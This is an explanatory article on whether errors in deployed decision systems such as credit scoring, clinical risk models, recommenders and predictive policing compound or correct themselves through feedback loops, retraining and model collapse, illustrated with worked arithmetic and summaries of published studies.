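# Do small errors in deployed decision systems compound or correct themselves over time?

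## What does it mean for an error to compound or to correct itself?

Banks, courts, police forces and online platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits in jail for a trial, where officers patrol and what people watch. Those decisions also shape the records that the organisations later use to judge and update their models. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose estimated chance of default is below 10%, and its model puts the chance for one group of applicants at 15% when the true figure is 5%. The bank turns the whole group away, so next year it has no repayment data from them that could reveal the error.

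The bank's model is a *deployed decision system*, meaning a model or rule in real use whose output decides, or helps to decide, what an organisation does to people or places. The term covers more than machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that replace or assist an official's judgement, from fixed rules to advanced AI. Such systems are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions.

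In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions change the data, or the world, that its later decisions depend on. The EU AI Act singles out such loops when it discusses biases that can lead to discrimination. Many loops arise through *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on data gathered since it went into use. A *reinforcing loop* makes an existing error larger, and a *correcting loop* makes it smaller. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that those names cause confusion, because writers in other fields call a loop negative when they dislike its results.

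The bank's trouble comes from *selective labels*. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when the organisation sees outcomes only for the cases it decided one way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, introduced the term with an example from bail: a court learns whether a defendant will return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. For the bank, a *false acceptance* (a loan to someone who defaults) shows up in the accounts, but a *false rejection* (the refusal of someone who would have repaid) does not. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the visible errors mostly harm the lender and the invisible ones mostly harm the applicant. The lender could fix the model, but it has less reason than the applicant to look for the invisible errors.

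The bank needs an *outside check* to find its false rejections, meaning evidence about the truth that does not depend on the system's own decisions. It can create some of this evidence through *exploration*, which means making a few decisions against the model's recommendation to learn their outcomes. Without such evidence, the error can end in *lock-in*, a state in which it persists because nothing in the loop reveals it.

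Psychologists have produced lock-in with human subjects. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call it a learning trap, a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. Bordalo (2025) summarises one of their experiments in *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*. Packages vary in colour, shape and other features, and each is worth −1 if it is both blue and square and +1 otherwise. Someone who decides after a few losses that blue is bad will avoid all blue packages, and so never discover that the blue ones that aren't square are worth +1. Rich and Gureckis report that people consistently fell into the trap, even with interventions that should have helped.

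### The error recursion

A short formula covers most of what a loop can do to an error:

next error = gain × present error + new error per round

or, in symbols, $e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + b$. A round is one pass through the loop, for instance a year of lending followed by retraining. The *gain*, $g$, is the factor by which the loop multiplies the existing error in one round. The new error, $b$, is whatever fresh mistake each round adds, perhaps because the economy has shifted or a batch of records was bad.

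If the gain is 0.8 and each round adds a new error of 1, the total error starts from zero, rises to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95 over the first four rounds, and eventually levels off at 5. At that level, each round removes a fifth of the error, which is 1, and adds 1 back. In general, for a gain $g$ below 1 and a new error $b$ each round, the error levels off at $b/(1-g)$. With a gain of 1, the loop removes nothing, so the error rises by 1 each round without end. With a gain of 1.1 and no new error, an initial error of 1 grows to about 6.7 after 20 rounds and about 117 after 50.

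So "does it compound or correct itself?" has at least four possible answers:

- The error fades. This happens when the gain is below one and nothing new comes in. At a gain of 0.8, an error of 1 is down to about 0.01 after 20 rounds.
- It settles at a steady residue, as in the example that levels off at 5.
- It locks in. The gain is exactly one, there is no new error, and the old one stays at its original size.
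- It runs away, because the gain is above one, or because the gain is one and each round adds an error in the same direction.

The bank that refuses the whole group is in the locked-in state, with an error of ten percentage points and a gain of one. If it granted the group a few loans each year, and retraining on those loans cut the error by a fifth each time, the gain would be 0.8, and after ten rounds the error would be about one point.

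An error can become large even when the gain is below one. If each round adds a new error of 1, the total error levels off at 20 with a gain of 0.95 and at 100 with a gain of 0.99. The runaway error in the example above takes 49 rounds to pass 100, so a weak correcting loop that keeps receiving new errors can be worse in practice than a runaway error.

The cases are also hard to tell apart early on, so an operator who watches the error rise for a few rounds learns very little about where it will end up. If each round adds a new error of 1, gains of 0.8, 1 and 1.1 give total errors of 2.4, 3.0 and 3.3 after three rounds, and 4.9, 20 and 57 after 20 rounds.

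The formula assumes that the gain stays constant, but real gains often change. Pagan and colleagues stress that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, of which this recursion is one. In nonlinear systems, growth can reach a limit, as when an estimated default rate can't go above 100%. Correcting feedback can also fail, by overshooting. If a bank responds to each error with a larger error in the opposite direction, the gain is something like −1.1, and the errors alternate in direction and grow. The same system can also be reinforcing under some conditions and correcting under others.

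*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes a claim that is common in the technical literature, that even small distortions compound over time in the loop between users, data and models. This claim assumes a gain of one or more, which the existence of a loop doesn't establish. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce biases. Baumann reprints the classification in a thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), but is a little less hopeful, writing that loops "occasionally mitigate" bias.

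### What the decision changes

Whether a feedback loop reinforces or corrects an error depends partly on which part of the process the decision alters. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five types according to the part altered.

| What the decision changes | Type of loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the pool | Sampling | People whose accents a speech recogniser handles badly stop using it, so later versions have even less of their speech to train on |
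| The person | Individual | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| The measured features | Feature | A borrower repays a loan and the borrower's credit score goes up |
| Which cases supply training labels | ML model | A hiring model gets performance data only on the applicants the firm hired |
| The outcome | Outcome | A borrower with a high risk score pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

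Several types can operate at once, and lending can involve all five. People can also respond strategically. A student might study harder to meet a published admission rule, which changes the person, or drill just for the entrance test, which changes only the measured feature.

Pagan and colleagues then simulated each type of loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In the feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation brought in accurate information about what users wanted, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. In the outcome loop, recommending the item raised the chance of a click by 20%, and not recommending it lowered the chance by the same amount. The model came to predict clicks instead of interest, and its estimates settled about 0.2 too high for one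 group and 0.2 too low for the other.

The sampling loop behaved more like lock-in. Users who got no recommendation left, and the platform replaced them with new users drawn in proportion to each group's current share. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there, even though the two groups had started almost equal in size. In the individual loop, recommendations pulled users' interests towards the extremes until they could not become more extreme.

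The ML model loop is the closest to the bank's position. Prediction errors quickly disappeared for the group that received recommendations but lingered for the group that didn't. The second group's errors eventually cleared only because measurement noise occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold, so the platform explored by accident. With less noise, those errors might have lasted much longer.

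The researchers chose the assumptions of these toy models to display each mechanism. The models show that different types of loops can end differently, but not how often each outcome occurs in practice.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Some errors fall in both directions, while others fall mostly in one. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this distinction for diagnostic labels, separating random noise from bias, such as the systematic underdiagnosis of one group of patients. When labels contain random noise, a model needs more data to reach the same performance. The noise also makes the model look worse than it is, because the labels used to test it contain mistakes too.

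In a loop with a gain of one, 100 systematic errors of size 1 add up to 100. If the errors are random and independent, with a typical size of 1, most of them cancel and the typical total is about 10.

But a loop can also turn random errors into systematic ones. People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they get a chance to correct an undeserved good impression but not an undeserved bad one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of research on this asymmetry, explains that underestimates are therefore less likely to be corrected than overestimates.

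*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise without complete avoidance. In one example, a learner samples an option twice when its true average value is zero. The learner then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they average below zero. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or about 0.17, because the ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final average across many learners is −0.14, and about 59% of learners underestimate the option.

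All of these learners averaged their results without prejudice. The bias came entirely from the rule for when to sample again. Denrell adds that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, but a bank that had bad luck with its first few borrowers from a small group and then stopped lending to that group collects no more samples that could correct its estimate.

### Errors in a case and errors in a model

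An error can be a wrong decision about one person or a wrong estimate in the model that affects many cases, and one kind of error can shrink while the other grows. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) discusses the finding that models with similar overall performance often differ markedly in their predictions for individuals. A retrained model can therefore be more accurate on average and still turn down a reliable borrower whom the old one would have accepted.

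Measured accuracy can also mislead. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In one, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the records. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct in the records, even if the patient would have lived with treatment. Retraining on these records would lower the risk estimate for patients whom the follow-up care had protected and confirm the high estimate for patients who might have survived.

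## When does retraining on a system's own data remove errors?

When a model's predictions become less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent cases. But if the old model influenced those cases, as in the two hospital examples, the retrained model will change the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts, as when a high risk score raises a borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely.

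### When retraining settles down

Suppose the default rate among a bank's borrowers, in per cent, averages 10 + 0.5 × the rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10%, and 15% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 15%, raises its interest rates to match, and sees 17.5% default. The next round gives 18.75%. The predictions approach 20%, where the predicted and actual rates match because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each round halves the distance from 20%, so the gain is 0.5.

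Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model just returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The symbols describe the data and the *loss*, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to make small:

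- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity. It limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, change by one unit. In the bank example it is 0.5.
- γ (gamma) is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. A large γ means a steep-sided valley with one clear lowest point.
- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

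Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the gain. For the squared error in the bank example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. At ε = 0.5, four rounds remove more than 90% of the distance. At 0.9, that takes 22 rounds. At 1.1, the bank's predictions would go from 10% to 21%, 33.1% and 46.4%, and keep rising until they reached 100%.

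*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues built a counterexample for each assumption. With finite samples, they need ε to be less than half of γ/β, and retraining then gets close to the stable model without reaching it. They also assume that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, which wouldn't hold for a bank that retrains through a recession.

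### A stable prediction can still be a bad one

When the bank predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, the prediction is exactly right, but the interest rates based on it cause half of those defaults. If the bank set its rates as though only 10% would default, 15% would. The prediction would be five points too low, but there would be a quarter fewer defaults. Retraining to remove that error would bring the default rate back to 20%.

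The locked-in bank that rejects a whole group also has a stable model, because retraining doesn't change its estimate. Convergence therefore removes the gap between the current model and a stable one, which may or may not be the error that matters.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from *performative optimality*, which means the lowest average loss once the model's effect on outcomes is counted. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the stable prediction is 75%, and it is correct. The optimal prediction is about 83%, although heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" here means optimal for the predictor, so a lender might achieve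 it by making its customers' outcomes more predictable, which the customers are unlikely to want. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity is low, so the distinction matters most where predictions strongly affect outcomes.

### Oscillation and delay

Fybish and Susnjak call a loop self-negating if predicting an outcome makes it less likely, as in their hospital readmission example. If the readmission rate is 30% − 0.5 × the predicted rate, the resting point is again 20%. Starting from 10%, the next predictions are 25%, 17.5% and 21.25%, so the error changes sign and halves each round. Sensitivity measures only the size of the response, so a slope of −0.5 counts as 0.5.

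In the most abrupt case that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No stable prediction exists, and with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Delay can turn a correcting loop into a reinforcing one. In a version of the hospital example, predictions start at 18% and data arrive one round late. If staff fit each new model only to the late data, the predictions still converge, but half as fast. If they instead adjust the *current* prediction by the *old* miss, the predictions run 18, 18, 21, 24, 22.5, 16.5, 12.8, 18, 28.9, 31.9. The swings grow because staff keep responding to misses they have already corrected. If they adjusted by only half of each old miss, the swings would die out.

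### When the model supplies the labels

In the examples so far, every new record contains something that really happened, but a model that labels its own training data gets no such evidence. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a photo-tagging model. Some users let the model tag their photos, others tag by hand, and the developer later collects all the tagged photos from the internet to train the next version.

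In their set-up, the developer keeps all the old data and in each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model. Let δ be the most bias that a single training run adds beyond what its training data already contain. If δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows, the total bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

When a model supplies some of the labels for its own retraining, its error approaches the limit given by the formula for a steady residue, *b*/(1 − *g*). Here *b* is the new error δ added in each round, and the gain *g* is the model's share of the new labels. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. Fresh human labels keep the gain below one, and without any the error grows without limit.

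The size of δ depends on how the model labels ambiguous cases. Suppose a dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors, and the photos don't show which is which. A model that always picks the more likely label tags everyone as a nurse, which makes the next dataset more skewed. If the model instead picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned, it tags two thirds of the people as nurses and the skew stays the same.

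Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. The first used a set of small pictures, half of them of dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew tenfold. The second task used photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were labeled "female". The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was large from the start. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. In activities where men were the majority, the share of "male" predictions rose.

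The third task was text completion, always with 80% model output. When the model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted bound. The researchers' explanation is that δ is not guaranteed to stay small with that method. The bound is therefore useful only to someone who can estimate δ, and a slow start in one task is weak evidence about what will happen in another.

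Retraining can make errors worse when people respond to the model. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) model college applicants who improve their qualifications to meet last year's admission rule. The college labels most of them with its own model and adds them to the training data. Because the accepted applicants look better than earlier ones, each year's new model accepts a larger share of applicants. Under some conditions the true share of qualified applicants falls at the same time, because a lenient rule gives people less reason to improve. If human labels are too scarce, the model ends up accepting everyone. In several of the paper's datasets, the acceptance rate moved toward 100% with one human label for every 20 model labels.

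### Model collapse, and what keeping the old data does

A generative model, which produces text or images, can supply all of its successor's training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the resulting decline *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

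The mechanism is sampling. If a word makes up one in 10,000 of the words in a language and the next training set has 5,000 words, the word will probably be missing. A model trained only on that set gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a bell curve's spread likewise shrinks to zero if each new curve is fitted to a sample drawn from the previous one. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that with *n* samples per round, the spread is gone after roughly *n* rounds, so large samples delay the loss considerably. A word survives for a time roughly proportional to its count in the original text.

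Shumailov and colleagues also tested repeated retraining on a small language model, OPT-125m, using Wikipedia text. In one version, each new model was trained only on the previous model's output. In the other, every training set also included a random 10% of the original text. The models got worse at predicting real text in both versions, but only slightly in the second. The second version also made twice as many training passes over the data, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

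In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, because new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the error on real stories rose from round to round. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset did not explain the difference, because models still deteriorated, though more slowly, when the synthetic data grew just as fast without the originals.

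For linear regression they could calculate the error exactly. The table gives it as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | π²/6 ≈ 1.64 |

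When each new batch is added to the existing data, the batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error, and the sum of those terms is finite. The original data are only 1% of the total after 100 rounds, but they still limit the error because every later batch comes from a model trained on data that include them. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) remarks that this is contrary to what one would naturally expect, since synthetic data eventually far outnumber the real data.

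But the error in the last row never falls below 1, because accumulation stops errors from piling up without removing the ones the first model made. In practice, it doesn't always stop them from piling up either. In a series of image models that generated faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. They also cite an earlier experiment, with another type of model and much less data, in which quality fell quickly even though the old data was kept. In all of these experiments, what the models were meant to learn stayed the same. If a bank kept training its model on loan records from before a recession, the model's predictions would partly reflect conditions that no longer hold.

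The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their proofs assume that each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, and the result of their own 10% experiment is consistent with the reply.

### Anchors and graders

Developers now often filter a model's output before training on it. The model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and the next version learns from those. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this loop, and its central equation is another error recursion. The quantity that feeds back is an early accepted output's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, over a rival that the model hasn't yet found.

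Without an anchor, the gain is one, so the accepted output keeps its full advantage over a rival and each round adds to it. If each round adds 1 to the log-odds, the accepted output is favoured by a factor of nearly 500 million after 20 rounds, and the model may never produce the rival, even if it is just as valid. An anchor pulls each new version part of the way back towards a fixed base model. If the pull sets the gain at 0.8, the same reinforcement levels off at a factor of about 55, so the rival remains unlikely but the model still has a real chance of producing it. Anchoring can't, however, supply anything that the base model lacks.

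The checker's mistakes matter more as the work gets harder. If 500 of every 1,000 candidates are invalid and the checker wrongly passes 1% of them, five bad items get in. That is tolerable when the batch also yields 100 genuine discoveries. But once the easy discoveries are used up and each batch yields only two genuine ones, most of what the model newly learns is false. Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that a fixed rate of false positives can become unsafe over time.

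A good checker doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained an open language model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using an automatic checker that rewarded only working code. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. These figures come from a single run, but shorter runs with different random seeds and a smaller model showed the same rise and collapse. The checker didn't depend on the model being trained, so corrupted labels are unlikely to be the cause. Lin interprets the collapse as over-optimisation, in which the model narrowed to a few rewarded patterns and lost its broader ability to write code.

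Penalties meant to keep the model from moving too far did not prevent the collapse, which is a reason for caution about anchors. In theory, a model's outputs can drift only so far, but even that much drift may be enough to ruin the code. Stopping each stage of training soon after its peak helped more. After ten stages, the runs that stopped early solved about 22% of problems on average, against 12% for the others, though only three runs stopped early.

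### Updating a model on labels it has influenced

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when mistakes like the earlier false prediction of death are recorded as facts and the next model learns from them.

Researchers simulated this feedback loop with hospital records, training a model on data from the 1990s and updating it yearly up to 2019. In the worst case, they recorded every false alarm as a death. The models became worse at ranking patients by true risk, and large neural networks declined fastest because they could memorise the false labels. A model in this loop can appear stable or even improving when measured against the recorded labels. A silent trial, in which the model runs but doctors don't see its predictions, can't reveal the problem because the predictions don't influence care and so can't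 corrupt the labels.

The worst case overstates the decline to expect in a ward where doctors sometimes disagree with the model. The decline was slower when only half of the false alarms became false labels. It was also slower than with a stricter alarm threshold that produced half as many false alarms, all of which became false labels. The stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random human corrections also catch some of the confident ones.

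Keeping the old records helped, as it did with model collapse. In a parallel test on income data, frequent updates did no extra harm as long as the original data stayed in the training set. They did considerable harm when a sliding window discarded older cases, because corrupted labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data. Attempts to identify the corrupted labels afterwards mostly failed, and on credit data no method did better than chance. The crudest remedy, retraining without any patient the model had flagged, worked best on the hospital data.

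Correct predictions can also make the records misleading, as in the readmission example. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem: a new score is miscalibrated if the old score was already prompting interventions. Estimates of the size of this effect differ widely. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome that it correctly leaves unflagged, after a single retraining.

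The effect looks smaller for a system in use. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome, then used that estimate to simulate retraining. Each retraining lowered the model's ranking accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive rounds. Removing patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate from the training data may reduce these losses. To do that, a hospital must record which patients the model flagged and what staff did in response. Most of the proposed remedies depend on such records, according to the 2023 simulation study.

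## Does predictive policing keep sending officers to the same places?

*Predictive policing* software uses crime records to forecast where crime will occur, which helps police departments decide where to patrol. Those records depend partly on where officers have already been. An officer on patrol may notice a drug deal that nobody would have reported, and the software will then rank that street higher. Critics argue that the software will keep sending officers back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate, because each visit produces records that seem to justify the next one.

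Whether predictive policing keeps sending officers to the same places depends largely on how much crime officers discover on patrol and how much their patrols prevent. Discovered crimes enter the records and raise the forecast for that area, while deterrence lowers it. The best-known simulations include discovery but not deterrence, so field evidence matters a great deal.

### How PredPol forecasts crime

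Most of the research concerns PredPol, a commercial program that ranks places, unlike the risk scores that courts use for individual defendants. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and predicts a crime rate for each. The method comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely. In a similar way, burglars often return to an area, and gang violence provokes retaliation. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explain in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the predicted rate in box *r* at time *t* is

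$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here μ is the box's constant background rate, and the sum covers all crimes recorded there earlier. Each crime immediately raises the forecast by θω, and ω sets how quickly that increase fades. For example, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the forecast by 0.03 crimes per day, and the increase fades to 0.011 after ten days.

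The department receives a map of the highest-ranked boxes for each shift, and officers patrol those boxes when they aren't answering calls. The formula uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may differ from where crime happens.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could check the police records against a separate estimate of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. They made this estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many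 drug arrests as the areas outside them.

The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so this disparity came from bias in the original data rather than from feedback.

Lum and Isaac added feedback to their simulation by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted boxes then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not that they do.

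PredPol's makers answered that the company uses neither arrests nor drug offences in its predictions, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) report in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Lum and Isaac responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that their own data were crime reports that included incidents without an arrest, and that any police data will reflect uneven attention from officers or uneven reporting by residents.

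That is a good defence of their point about inherited bias, but a weaker one of the claim that bias compounds. Someone whose car is stolen will usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so patrols probably add few car thefts to the records.

### How a small difference can attract every patrol

Ensign and colleagues studied the feedback mathematically, using an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A (red) and B (black), and each day goes as follows:

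1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls represents both the share of crime the department believes is in A and the chance that it sends a patrol there. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

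If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half of the patrols. But the urn does not tend to return to half, because each area's expected share tomorrow equals its share today, a gain of one. Early luck pushes the share up or down, and as the urn fills, each new ball matters less and the share settles where it is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with three red and one black, A has a seven in eight chance of permanently getting more than half of the patrols.

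Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If patrols start evenly split, B yields 11 of every 21 discoveries, or 52.4%, which is the share of patrols it should get. But those discoveries add more black balls than red ones to the urn, so B gets more visits and an even larger share of the next discoveries. At every stage, the ratio of new black balls to new red ones is on average 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

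B can take a very long time to dominate the total. On average, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's, so if each area starts with one ball, A would need about 3.5 billion balls before B held 90% of the total, which is more crimes than any city records. If B's crime rate is twice A's, A needs only about nine balls. The drift also speeds up if old records expire, as in PredPol, which trains on a rolling window of recent data.

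The researchers tested the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. They compared the two regions with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top region should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending it 100%. The same thing happened when they compared the top region with a randomly chosen one, although the top region's correct share was 61%.

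When the researchers simulated PredPol itself, the predicted shares fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. The steady rise to 100% is therefore a result from the urn model and only suggestive evidence about the commercial product.

### What residents' reports can correct

In practice, departments also use crimes that residents report, which provide evidence from places where no officer was present. Suppose the crime rates are 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, so A should get a third of the patrols. With that split, officers discover four times as much crime in B as in A, because B has twice the crime and twice the patrols. Residents still report only twice as much crime in B. If the department gives both sources equal weight, only 28.6% of the combined records come from A, so A's share of patrols begins to fall.

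It stops falling when A's share of patrols equals its share of new records. Ensign and colleagues give this resting point as

$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}$$

where λ* is the share that A would get from reports alone, here one third. The weights on reported and discovered incidents are *w*ᵣ and *w*ᵈ, which add up to one, and *r* and *d* are the rates at which residents report crimes and officers discover them. Ensign and colleagues assume that both rates equal the true crime rate.

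With equal weights, κ = (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.1) = 3, so A's share is *x*\* = 2 − √3, or about 27%. If reports get a tenth of the weight, κ falls to one third and A's share falls to about 9%.

| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols in A | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 32.5% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 26.8% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 8.9% | 24.4 |
| 0% | 0% | 33.3 |

Crime reports from the public make the error level off instead of growing unchecked, much as fresh human labels do for a model that trains on its own output. The remaining error is small when reports make up most of the data and large when they don't.

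Ensign and colleagues propose removing the remaining bias by discarding each area's discovered incidents in proportion to its share of patrols. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates, but A gets 90% of the patrols. Officers then discover 90 incidents in A for every ten in B. The department drops 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give extra weight to people the survey was unlikely to reach. With this correction, the urn model moved to the true crime rates, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio, though they were still noisy.

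The correction works only if officers patrol every area at least occasionally. In the simulations, chance decides where the officer goes, so both areas get some visits. A department that patrols only the highest-ranked boxes discovers nothing elsewhere, and discarding records can't replace the ones it never collected. It would need to patrol other boxes sometimes and log where its officers went.

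Ensign and colleagues also assume that reports and discoveries reflect actual crime. They acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they say their solution might not work in that case.

### When some areas report less

In Colombia's national surveys, victims say they report 29% of crimes to the police. The figure is 45% in Bogotá and 16% in rural areas, according to *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025). Suppose residents of one neighbourhood report 120 crimes, which is 75% of the total, while residents of another report 100, which is 50%. The second neighbourhood had more crimes, 200 compared with 160, even though its residents reported fewer.

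Akpinar and colleagues examined how differences in crime reporting affect a forecast. They simulated crimes in Bogotá, using a survey of about 10,000 residents in 19 districts, and then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with medium or high crime and high reporting. The shift occurred with both a PredPol-style model and a simple moving average. They used similar models to generate and forecast the crimes, so a poorly chosen forecasting model is unlikely to explain the shift.

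This simulation had no patrols and so no feedback. Unequal reporting adds a new error to every round of data, always in the same direction, and discarding *discovered* incidents does not remove it. A department would need evidence from outside its own records, such as a victim survey, but few surveys are detailed enough to compare districts within a city.

It is also hard to guess which neighbourhoods are disadvantaged. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which 44% of assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. A department that assumed low reporting in Black neighbourhoods could therefore adjust its forecast in the wrong direction.

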